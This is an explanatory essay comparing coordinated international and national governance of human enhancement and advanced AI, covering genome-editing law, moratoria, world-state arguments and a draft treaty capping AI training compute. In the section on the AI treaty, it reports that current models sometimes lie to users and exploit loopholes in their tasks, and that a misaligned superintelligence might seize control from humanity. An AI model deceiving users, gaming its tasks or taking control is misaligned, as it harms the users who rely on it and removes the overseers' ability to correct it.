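# International or National Governance of Human Enhancement and Advanced AI

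## What is being decided, and at what level

Human enhancement is the use of a drug, a genetic change or a device to raise a healthy person's abilities rather than to treat a disease. Advanced AI means today's most capable general artificial intelligence systems and their more capable successors. Either could eventually produce minds far more capable than those of people living now, so governments have to decide how far and how fast each technology should go. They can decide this at the international or national level. On a coordinated path, countries decide together what anyone may develop and when, through shared rules, a joint project or a common authority. On a national path, each country sets its own rules and pace without needing any other country's consent.

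### The two technologies

Drugs are the most familiar means of enhancement. For example, a student with no attention disorder might take methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) to study for longer. The effect wears off within hours and is not passed on to children.

Embryo selection depends on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and often produce several embryos to choose from. Clinics already test embryos for serious inherited diseases before deciding which to implant. Choosing for expected height or intelligence would follow the same steps. Selection doesn't change an embryo's genes, so the choice is limited to the combinations of genes that the two parents happened to produce.

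Heritable genome editing removes that limit. A scientist changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm used for reproduction, and descendants inherit the change. The usual tool is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a place the scientist chooses. A newer version, base editing, swaps a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Finally, brain implants are electrodes that read or stimulate nerve cells. Doctors use them to treat Parkinson's disease and paralysis, while using them to sharpen a healthy person's memory or attention is still a prospect.

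Gene editing does not always affect the next generation. When doctors edit the blood cells of a patient with sickle cell disease, the patient's children do not inherit the change. Scientists also edit embryos for research without starting a pregnancy. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, call this laboratory work germline editing and reserve "heritable" for cases where the embryos are transferred to a uterus. The distinction matters because many countries tolerate the research but forbid using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

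Enhancement is harder to separate from therapy than the definition suggests. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, Hunt's CNN report of July 2026, describes how Dietrich Egli of Columbia University used base editing in newly fertilised eggs to put a mutation into PCSK9, a gene that helps to regulate cholesterol. Egli chose PCSK9 because researchers had already studied it closely as a target for non-heritable editing, and he regards any clinical use as a long way off. If a clinic one day offered parents an edit that kept their child's cholesterol low for life, the embryo would have no disease to treat. Even without the edit, the child might never have heart trouble, or might prevent it with tablets.

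Whether the cholesterol edit counts as prevention or enhancement depends on the definition used. In 2022 a committee of the Council of Europe, the 46-country human rights organisation, defined a preventive purpose as aiming to avoid the occurrence of a disease or disorder (quoted in Scott, 2024, *Heritable human genome editing*). The edit fits that definition. *The global governance of genetic enhancement technologies* (Rueda Etxebarria, 2024) defines genetic enhancement as the improvement of traits that are not pathological, and the edit fits this definition too, because an ordinary cholesterol gene is not pathological. Rueda Etxebarria notes the same doubt about the work of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who in 2018 announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Some writers would class that edit as an enhancement of immunity.

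Scott has a good explanation of why people still use the word "treatment" in policy debates. She argues that they use it to mean a serious purpose, and so to distinguish avoiding grave disease from uses that are harder to justify. If she is right, someone applying a rule that permits therapy and forbids enhancement must still judge which purposes are serious, and two countries could apply the same words and reach different answers.

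Advanced AI is general, meaning that one system can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI programs did a single job. Companies train such systems by adjusting billions of numerical settings, known as weights, in data centres full of specialised chips. The most advanced form would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, and forecasters disagree about when anyone will. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks recent progress by the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used a stricter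 80% success rate and estimated a doubling time of a little over four months.

Some writers treat the two technologies as one question because both could change which minds shape the future. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists machine intelligence, the genetic improvement of human beings and brain–computer interfaces as possible routes to minds much greater than ours. Rueda Etxebarria reasons similarly about genetics alone. Heritable changes could add up over many generations until they altered the species, so he thinks humanity should see itself as a collective agent deciding about its own remote future.

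The two technologies are less alike in their timescales. A child whose parents had her edited as an embryo in 2027 would start adult work in the 2040s, while an AI company may release several models in a year. This difference affects course correction, which means noticing that a policy or technology is doing harm and changing it in time. In an ordinary drug trial, doctors can begin with tiny doses and stop if a patient reacts badly. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) points out that heritable editing allows neither precaution, because once a doctor has placed an edited embryo in the uterus, nobody can take the edit back, and the person who grows from it may pass it on. A company can switch off an AI model on its own servers overnight, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the weights. Both technologies could therefore end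 in lock-in, a situation that is very hard to reverse, but by different routes and on different timescales.

Heritable editing would require a fertility clinic, a skilled embryologist and laboratory supplies, all of which many countries have. Training the largest AI systems requires data centres that cost billions of dollars and draw as much electricity as a city. Governing both would therefore mean monitoring many small clinics and a few very large data centres.

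### Five degrees of coordination

People who call for "international governance" may mean anything from a shared register to a world government. It helps to distinguish five degrees, each of which leaves a country less freedom to decide than the one before.

The lightest form of international governance is sharing information. Countries tell one another, or a common body, what researchers are doing and what has gone wrong, and each remains free to act as it likes. Rosemann and colleagues recount that a World Health Organization (WHO) committee on genome editing suggested a global registry of research as its first step. Rueda Etxebarria describes proposals for an observatory that would collect information and follow the ethical debate, and for a channel, perhaps at the WHO, through which scientists could report unethical experiments. The counterpart for AI is the United Nations' scientific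 panel.

Under common minimum standards, countries agree on rules that each must follow, and each may set stricter ones at home. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine, sets such standards for genetic changes, and the Council of Europe has written another convention for AI.

A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt that the parties plan to review and then lift or extend. After He Jiankui's announcement, the geneticist Eric Lander and colleagues proposed one in the journal *Nature* in 2019. Countries would voluntarily allow no clinical use of heritable editing for about five years while they built an international framework. Laboratory research on embryos not meant for implantation would continue. No moratorium on AI has been agreed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a well-known open letter asking developers to pause the training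 of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Governments did not take up the proposal.

In a joint project, countries go beyond restraint and pool money and staff to build a technology together. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions proposals to model an AI body on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which its member states fund and run jointly. None has led to a shared programme to build advanced AI. Enhancement has no joint project either. The nearest precedent is the Human Genome Project, in which laboratories in several countries sequenced the human genome between 1990 and 2003 but did not try to improve it.

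The highest level of governance would be a world authority able to make and enforce decisions over all states. Bostrom calls such an authority a "singleton" if nothing can challenge it. No world authority exists for either technology, and the institutions that people propose would have far less power. Several of the AI plans that Natorski lists are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under agreements that states have accepted but does not govern those states. For genome editing, the political scientist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a Global Deliberative Assembly with no power to legislate, made up of at least 100 citizens drawn by lot from around the world.

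A country on a national path can be as strict or as permissive as it chooses, without asking other governments. British law lets doctors place in a woman only eggs, sperm and embryos with unaltered nuclear DNA, with an exception for mitochondrial replacement, a technique against certain inherited diseases that swaps the small energy-producing structures outside the cell's nucleus. Britain is liberal about research, however. Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023) note in *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* that the British regulator allowed the Francis Crick Institute in London in 2016 to edit human embryos with CRISPR, provided that the scientists implanted none and grew none past 14 days. China wrote a ban on implanting edited embryos into its Civil Code and its Criminal Law after the He case. South Africa's health department published guidelines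 in May 2024 that Zou and colleagues find more encouraging towards heritable editing than those of other countries.

A country with strict rules cannot by itself keep its neighbours' rules strict. Rosemann and colleagues interviewed British scientists, IVF doctors, regulators and patient groups, many of whom expected couples to travel for heritable editing as they already do for surrogacy. A report by the American national academies had warned of "regulatory havens" that would attract both clinics and customers. This is an example of a more general problem that Bostrom and others call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them effectively makes the decision for everyone.

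### The rules for enhancement in December 2026

The firmest international rule is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997. It binds the states that have joined. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* put their number at 29 in 2020, all European; Britain is not among them. The article allows attempts to modify the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants".

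Most readers, including the Center for Genetics and Society, take the second condition as a plain ban on heritable editing, but Scott thinks this is open to argument. She reasons that a doctor who edits an embryo aims to change that embryo, and that a change in the resulting person's future children could count as an effect of the procedure rather than its aim. The distinction is thin, since everyone involved would know that the edit can be inherited. Scott also limits the argument to avoiding serious disease. The first condition already rules out genetic enhancement, in adults as well as embryos, because it applies to every intervention that seeks to modify the genome. The drafters had enhancement in mind, and their explanatory report described their ultimate fear as the deliberate production of individuals or whole groups with chosen characteristics.

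UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a declaration that covers far more countries but is much more softly worded. Its member states unanimously adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in November 1997. Article 1 describes the genome as the basis of human unity and, in a symbolic sense, as the heritage of humanity. Advocates of a global approach cite that phrase to argue that no country should alter alone what belongs to everyone. Article 24 asks UNESCO's bioethics committee to identify practices that could offend against human dignity, and gives interventions in the germ line (eggs, sperm and embryos) as an example. That wording is tentative, and the German Ethics Council, which Scott cites, found no explicit prohibition in the text. A declaration also does not bind states as a treaty does.

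In 2021, the WHO's expert committee produced a governance framework, a position paper and a set of recommendations on genome editing. Nicol and colleagues say the framework sets this work apart from the many earlier expert reports. The framework advises on how governments, funders, journals and scientific bodies might oversee genome editing. The committee acknowledged that it "encourages but cannot mandate" a coordinated global approach, and it expected countries with different politics, histories and religions to prefer different rules if no such approach emerged.

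A newer text, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, covers brain implants and related devices. UNESCO says its 194 member states adopted it on 11 November 2025 and presents it as the first global standard in the field. According to Smedley (2025), it took effect the next day, after six years of work. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that it is not binding and that UNESCO addresses it to research organisations and private companies as well as governments. UNESCO argues for acting globally because data that could be used to infer a person's mental states can cross the world in milliseconds, and a government's decision to allow the devices in workplaces or schools can have consequences abroad.

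Drugs and embryo selection have no comparable instrument of their own. The United Nations' 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances controls methylphenidate because people abuse it, but each country decides which conditions doctors may prescribe it for. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits eugenic practices, in particular those aimed at the selection of persons. An official note ties the phrase to organised programmes such as sterilisation campaigns, and Scott doubts that the drafters meant to cover parents' private decisions.

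At the national level, published counts of laws on heritable editing need some care. The broadest count comes from Françoise Baylis and three colleagues, two of them at the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. In 2020 they looked at 106 countries and found that 78 had a policy on heritable editing. Of these, 75 prohibited it, 70 outright and five with possible exceptions. The other three policies were too unclear to classify, and none permitted it. Zou and colleagues write of 70 countries with clear policies against heritable editing, and Hunt refers to "the law in 70 countries". That figure matches the outright prohibitions and leaves out the five with possible exceptions.

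The word "law" is also a little strong. The researchers classified policy documents, and three of them, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021), explained in *Response to Levrier*, a reply to a critic, that they had gone by the text and had not tried to predict how a court might interpret it. An older and smaller survey, *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, separated statutes from guidelines. Of the 39 countries it covered, 25 had bans in legislation, four had bans in guidelines, nine were ambiguous and one was restrictive. Policies on laboratory research are quite different. Of the 96 countries in the 2020 study with any relevant policy on genome editing, 11 permitted editing embryos that would not be implanted, 19 prohibited it, four prohibited it with exceptions, six were unclear and 56 had no policy on it.

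The Center for Genetics and Society concludes from the agreement among its 75 countries that a global accord may well be possible. Three years later, Nicol and colleagues still found no country that clearly allowed heritable editing, apart from mitochondrial replacement. But much of this agreement consists of separate national decisions that happen to coincide. Outside the Oviedo states, a parliament can reverse its decision without breaking a commitment to any other country. The 78 countries with a policy are also only about two-fifths of the world's total. Nicol and colleagues are somewhat reassured that most countries without rules also lack the technical means. That was a fair description in 2023, but it is not a safe thing to rely on for long.

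The United States shows how much a word like "prohibit" can cover. Zou and colleagues count it among the 70, but its barrier is a rider, a clause that Congress attaches to the yearly spending act for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA for an exemption for investigational use, which normally takes effect 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. Section 734 of the act for fiscal year 2026, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5371*, bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. The law then treats the application as never received, so the 30-day period never begins, the exemption cannot take effect, and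 no trial can lawfully start.

The section differs from a criminal ban in several ways. It creates no offence and sets no penalty. It restricts the agency, and a clinic that went ahead anyway would have to answer under the general drug laws. It does not cover laboratory work on embryos, which scientists in most states may do with private or state money, according to Zou and colleagues. It makes no distinction between therapy and enhancement, so no one has to decide which of the two an edit to lower cholesterol would be. It also expires with the budget. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) traces the clause to fiscal year 2016 and reports that a House committee had to vote in 2019 to put it back into that year's bill.

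Congress has again begun to renew the rider. The fiscal 2027 bill that the House passed in June contains the clause (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). The Senate had passed none of its spending bills by late November, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), and a stopgap was funding the government until 11 December, largely at the 2026 level. Stopgaps ordinarily carry over the previous year's conditions along with its money, so the rider presumably still applied at the start of December. Whether it applies after 11 December depends on what Congress passes next.

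### The rules for AI in December 2026

Natorski describes the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as the first binding international regulation of AI. Whether it belongs to the coordinated or the national path depends on which country is considering it. For the Union's 27 members, it is a common rule that none can drop alone, while for the United States or China it is the decision of one foreign jurisdiction, which their companies must follow to sell there.

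The Act bans a few practices outright and sets duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The rules for general-purpose models are more relevant here. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the Union's executive, can have a model withdrawn from the market. But the Act does not limit how capable a model may be, and it exempts military uses and any research and development done before a product reaches the market.

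The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding treaty that countries outside Europe may join. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must keep the design and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3, the convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. The convention does not limit the size of the systems a country may train.

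No treaty appears to limit how capable an AI system a country or company may develop. Natorski reports that a United Nations advisory body counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles in 2024 but found no comprehensive global framework. He describes what states have negotiated since then as soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. He also cites a review that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. The Future of Life Institute, which wants such institutions, acknowledges in its inventory *Global Governance of AI* that nearly all of them remain on paper, with the UN panel and an accompanying UN dialogue as possible exceptions. The inventory lists no existing initiatives under emergency response or under compliance, which includes verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

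## The case for deciding together

People who want countries to decide together disagree about how much authority that requires. Some would settle for a temporary halt, while others think only a world state would have enough power. In *The International Governance of AI*, Daniel Faggella defines the question most broadly, treating advanced AI and human enhancement as one decision about which minds should come after ours. Faggella runs Emerj, a research company that follows the business uses of AI. The United Nations usually invites him to speak about near-term security problems such as deepfakes, but he would like the conversation to move on to what humanity should turn itself into.

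### One plan for future minds

Faggella expects both extremely powerful AI and cognitive enhancement through brain implants to become workable between about 2040 and 2060. He claims that humans matter morally because they have rich conscious lives and can understand and create things, and that the arrival of beings with far greater powers of understanding would therefore be the most important event in the history of the earth.

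He also assumes that people always act in their own interest (psychological egoism). He expects countries and companies to race for any technology that promises an unchallenged lead, and he thinks that once such technologies exist, a war could end humanity. In his view, every species eventually dies out or becomes something else, and technology speeds this up. He thinks people can slow and steer the process but can't stop it.

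He therefore wants a global body with two tasks. The first is to draw up and keep revising a "map" of the futures humanity might move towards, showing which are desirable. The body would start with very distant goals, work back to scenarios for the next 100 to 200 years and then the next 20 to 60, and then ask what policies countries would need today to get there. It would need the support of governments and the public. The second task is to write standards for the lawful development and use of these technologies, with an international task force to detect stockpiling, aggression and reckless development. He expects this to be far more complicated than the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

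Faggella acknowledges that agreement on preferable futures is "probably impossible", and that agreement on how to regulate the technologies probably is too. He doubts that anyone can forecast the risks, or that a global bureaucracy could keep up. He also thinks united governance might require a war, which might kill everyone. Inspectors might have little to look for, since AI is only code. He illustrates this with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven.

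These concessions weaken the case for the map more than the case for standards. The map requires people to agree about what humanity should become, and he has just said that they probably won't. Standards require less agreement. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and let each other count them, despite their deep disagreements, because each wanted to know what the other had.

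The premise that countries always act selfishly also creates a difficulty, because they would then obey a global body only while it benefits them. Faggella accepts this, and calls the idea of teaching humanity to be unselfish "literally impossible". He asks instead for an international order that benefits people broadly and guards against selfish motives, but he does not describe how it would work.

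### Is the genome everyone's business?

Rueda Etxebarria makes a more detailed case, but only about genetic enhancement. He gives four reasons to govern it globally: research crosses borders, the genome is a common heritage, enhancement could transform the species, and patients travel. Each shows that one country's choices can affect people elsewhere. That is enough to justify cooperation, but not a common decision in which a country may not go ahead until the others agree.

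Gene-editing laboratories work in international networks, and Rueda Etxebarria reports that most scientists in the field think self-regulation is inadequate and want global guidelines. He also notes that prominent researchers in several countries knew about He Jiankui's experiment before the public did. Their knowledge is a good argument for the reporting channel mentioned earlier, but each country could still make its own rules. Laboratories can also collaborate under different laws, each doing what its own government allows.

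The heritage argument would directly support a common decision if it worked. The philosopher Françoise Baylis, who led the count of national policies described earlier, writes that the genome, metaphorically speaking, "belongs to all of us". On that view, changing it would require common consent, just as co-owners of a house normally need each other's consent before they knock down a wall. But parents usually pass on several dozen new mutations to each child, and nobody thinks they should ask the world's permission. And if a doctor replaces a disease-causing variant with the version that most people already carry, no new variant enters the human gene pool. Sheila Jasanoff and colleagues, whom Rueda Etxebarria quotes on this point, ask for decisions that are accountable to humanity as a whole. A government could partly meet that demand by publishing its reasons and answering objections, while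 still making the decision itself.

The argument about the species is harder to answer with cooperation alone. Rueda Etxebarria thinks that enhanced and unenhanced populations might eventually stop having children together and become separate species. Separate national decisions would handle this poorly, because a split could arise from one country enhancing its population while its neighbours did not, and no country could then reverse it alone. But he places this in the very long term. More than 130 million babies are born each year, and a few hundred edited children among them would make no noticeable difference to the species. Someone who accepts his argument might reasonably want countries to start keeping a shared count of edited births now, and to agree on a number at which they would have to decide together.

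The best practical argument for a common rule is that people can travel to avoid national ones. When a couple goes abroad to have an embryo edited, their child grows up in the stricter country, which must deal with the results of another country's rules. A government can try to control what its residents do abroad, as some Australian jurisdictions have by making it a crime to pay for surrogacy overseas. But to enforce a ban on editing, prosecutors would have to prove what a foreign clinic had done to an embryo. A regional agreement would help only a little, because a single permissive country with well-equipped clinics could serve customers from everywhere. The argument therefore supports a minimum standard accepted by nearly every country with capable clinics. The standard could be narrow, covering safety and record-keeping, so countries could adopt it without agreeing on whether enhancement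 is good.

### From rivalry to a world state

A minimum standard is only useful if countries keep to it when they could gain by ignoring it. In *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies*, Haiden (2022) thinks they would ignore it. He takes no side on whether enhancement is good, but assumes people will want to regulate at least some of it and asks what would have to change before their moral arguments could have any effect.

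He begins with international anarchy, political scientists' term for the absence of any power above states. Nobody can reliably hold a government to a rule the way a government can hold its citizens to one. Suppose two countries promise not to enhance their soldiers. Each gains by cheating if the other keeps the promise, and each is in danger if it keeps the promise while the other cheats. In this prisoner's dilemma, both may end up enhancing their soldiers even though both might prefer that neither enhanced anybody.

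The problem remains even when people have good intentions. Haiden imagines a group of ethicists whose government plans to make its soldiers tougher and switch off their empathy. They want to sabotage the programme, and a similar group in a hostile neighbouring country promises to do the same there. If the second group is sincere but gets caught, the first group will have handed its own country over to the neighbour's enhanced soldiers.

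He grants that most enhancements would not have such high stakes, but thinks the same reasoning applies to trade. A country that refused to enhance its workers might lose markets and jobs to one that did, so its regulators would have a reason to secretly allow enhancement. He also does not think deterrence can help as it has with nuclear weapons, which leaders hesitate to use because they expect retaliation. A country that makes its people more intelligent has not attacked anyone, and its rivals would have no more reason to retaliate than if it had spent the money on schools.

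Haiden then considers three things that might make anarchy less harmful. The first is international institutions. They make promises more reliable because members know they will have to deal with each other again, and a country that cheats may find little support later. He accepts that this works when the stakes are modest, but thinks enhancement could offer gains large enough to make cheating worthwhile. He also expects countries with little research of their own to join, hoping to benefit from shared oversight, while the leading countries stay out. Optimists often cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Haiden replies that substitutes were already available, so countries would probably have used less of those chemicals anyway.

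Next he considers a world made up entirely of democracies, since democracies rarely fight one another, but he argues that they still compete. Americans came to see Japan as their main economic rival while both countries were democracies and allies. Voters tend to oppose wars because wars hurt them, and for the same reason they might vote out a leader whose caution about enhancement had lost them their jobs.

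His last candidate is shared norms. Norms have spread on matters that don't threaten a state's power, such as votes for women. He thinks they are fragile where power is at stake, and notes that American military officials considered using nuclear weapons in Korea even as a taboo against them was emerging.

After rejecting all three, he concludes that only a world state could regulate enhancement. He does not want anyone to impose it by force. Instead, he thinks philosophers should prepare for it by drafting a possible constitution and arguing that solidarity can extend across national borders. He points out that a person in Florida has no natural reason to feel closer to someone in Alaska than to a Canadian.

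This last step is the weakest part of the argument. States would have to give up their sovereignty while still under anarchy, and Haiden has just argued that under anarchy they will not give up even one profitable technology. He relies on a gradual change in people's loyalties to make this possible, but shared loyalty depends on norms, which he dismissed on the grounds that rivalry overrides them. If cosmopolitan feeling could become strong enough to dissolve countries, it could presumably support a treaty on enhancement well before then.

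Haiden also considers his three remedies separately, and never asks what an institution could do with a strong norm behind it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some precedent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that states in the treaty accepted inspections by an international body, a degree of outside control they had never accepted before, and attributes this to their belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. So states do sometimes accept intrusive limits on things that would make them stronger, if they are frightened enough. Haiden could fairly respond that few people are frightened of other countries having more intelligent children.

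It is also unclear how much a state would gain. Heritable changes would take about twenty years to reach the workforce, and by then most of the leaders who approved them would have left office. As described earlier, 75 countries prohibit heritable editing and none clearly permits it. These prohibitions are only weak evidence that ethics will still outweigh competition once someone can offer a safe enhancement that works. Nobody can yet offer an edit that would give a country an advantage, so countries give up almost nothing by prohibiting heritable editing, and by Haiden's own reasoning about the ozone treaty, states readily accept rules they would have followed anyway.

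A world state would end competition between countries, but parents would still compete on behalf of their children. Haiden mostly sets this aside because he thinks rivalry between states is the stronger force. But if parents everywhere wanted taller or cleverer children, a democratic world government could face the same pressure as a national one to relax its rules. Haiden also concedes that a world state is unlikely, that it might lead to a global civil war, and that people would have nowhere to flee if it became autocratic.

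### Competition as a form of evolution

Bostrom made a related argument about a much longer period in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which many minds are digital and can copy and modify themselves. Some would spend part of their time and money on friendship, music and play. Others would spend everything on earning more and making more copies, and would soon outnumber the rest. Over many rounds of copying, the things that make life worth living could disappear even though nobody wanted them to. In the most extreme case, the surviving minds would be highly productive but have no conscious experiences.

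A single country could not prevent this by protecting its own way of life, because it would steadily lose size and power relative to less scrupulous rivals. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a global policy that changed which traits succeed. For instance, an authority could tax minds that only expand and subsidise those that live in ways people value.

Such an authority would need to be a singleton, the unchallengeable world authority mentioned earlier. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, lists effective control over taxation as one of its powers. In the 2004 essay, Bostrom says a singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a stable alliance of leading powers.

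In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses the same worry and finds more ways to avoid the outcome. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, and larger populations tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, without anyone having decided that this should happen.

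Assadi thinks any one of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Strong coordination among many states could do the same without one. Or defence could become so much stronger than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and survive. He suggests hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands were in this position until ships could reach them.

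To show that coordination can work without a ruler, Assadi describes the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, then each moved one spot a day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers did the monitoring themselves, which is much easier in a small community than among governments with secret laboratories. Assadi suggests that states might make their promises more believable by depositing large sums that they would forfeit if they cheated, an idea others have proposed for climate treaties. He also counts the ozone agreement as a real success, whereas Haiden explains it away.

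Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If someone puts these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 70%, their product is about 29%. These numbers are only an illustration, since Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate. To bring the result below 1%, that person would have to be more than 99% sure that at least one of the conditions will hold, or about 79% sure of each in turn. The figure should be lower for anyone who thinks that extinction or an AI takeover may come first.

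The bound assumes that competition is certain to decide the future if all three conditions fail. This is plausible over millions of years but less so over the next century. Assadi himself notes that countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Governments are choosing policies for the coming decades, so the argument gives them a reason to want some lasting form of coordination eventually, but not necessarily to create it now.

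Moreover, one of the three conditions favours national paths. A country with strong enough defences could set its own rules without having to match anyone else's, so Bostrom's conclusion holds only if countries cannot build such defences. Assadi suspects that promoting coordination among states is more promising than promoting world government, which risks global tyranny. He also suggests that if competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has, deliberately restraining competition might not achieve much.

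### Agreeing to stop

These arguments don't establish which agreement a government should sign. The practical proposals fall into two groups. Some would have countries agree to stop developing a technology, and others would have them build it together or share it.

The five-year moratorium on heritable genome editing that Eric Lander and colleagues proposed in 2019 is a modest example of stopping. Afterwards, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, and established that the use was justified and that its own society broadly agreed. Other countries could object but not veto the decision. The proposal therefore combines a common halt with national decisions about what comes next. In May 2025, three international, American and European societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year halt. Many of their members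 develop treatments that patients do not pass on to their children, and they presumably also want the public to distinguish these treatments from heritable editing.

Rueda Etxebarria collects the objections to a moratorium. Some supporters of a moratorium think a voluntary one is too weak and want scientists to boycott colleagues who do the work. Some opponents call it unnecessary in countries that already have strict laws, and harmful elsewhere because it would hold up promising science. Kerry Lynn Macintosh, a law professor, fears it would delay treatments for inherited diseases, add to the stigma that edited children may face, and in practice never end.

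An international moratorium would change little inside countries with strict laws, but it would still be useful because it would give their neighbours a commitment to cite, which a purely national law does not.

The equivalent proposal for AI is far more demanding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

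Advocates of deciding together begin with how developers make AI systems. An AI's behaviour emerges from training rather than from instructions engineers write line by line, and nobody can reliably give a system a chosen goal or predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. A far more capable system with the wrong goals might permanently take control from humanity, leaving no chance to correct the mistake.

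Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents did not go that high, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. They note that governments already impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A stronger objection would be that developers may be able to solve the problem in time.

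If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, neither sharing information nor setting separate national rules would be enough. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. An out-of-control superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built, so a country could not protect itself by choosing not to build one. This comes closer to showing that countries need to decide together than any argument for governing enhancement does. Scher and colleagues also think time is short, citing independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033, well before the period Faggella had in mind.

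Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. They would encourage other countries to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would pressure reluctant ones with sanctions. No one could train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. The open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid a new training run on that scale.

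People could keep using existing AI systems. But better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, so the draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to monitor. Inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty has drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose secrets. The treaty would also create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more. They acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for the treaty did not exist, and they propose introducing it in stages. The halt might last for decades, and ending it would need careful planning. Finke reviewed a range of arms-control and environmental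 treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement.

The draft also gives "deciding together" a rather narrow meaning, since two governments would make the most important decisions, at least at first. Brazil and Nigeria would have no seat on the council, though neither has much say now over what American and Chinese companies build.

### Agreeing to build or share

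Other people accept that racing is dangerous but don't want to give up the technology. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches humans across all intellectual work). The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a halt on everyone else and share the benefits. In the same year Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues described a looser partnership between governments and companies, which would develop leading AI systems and expand access to them in countries that could not build their own.

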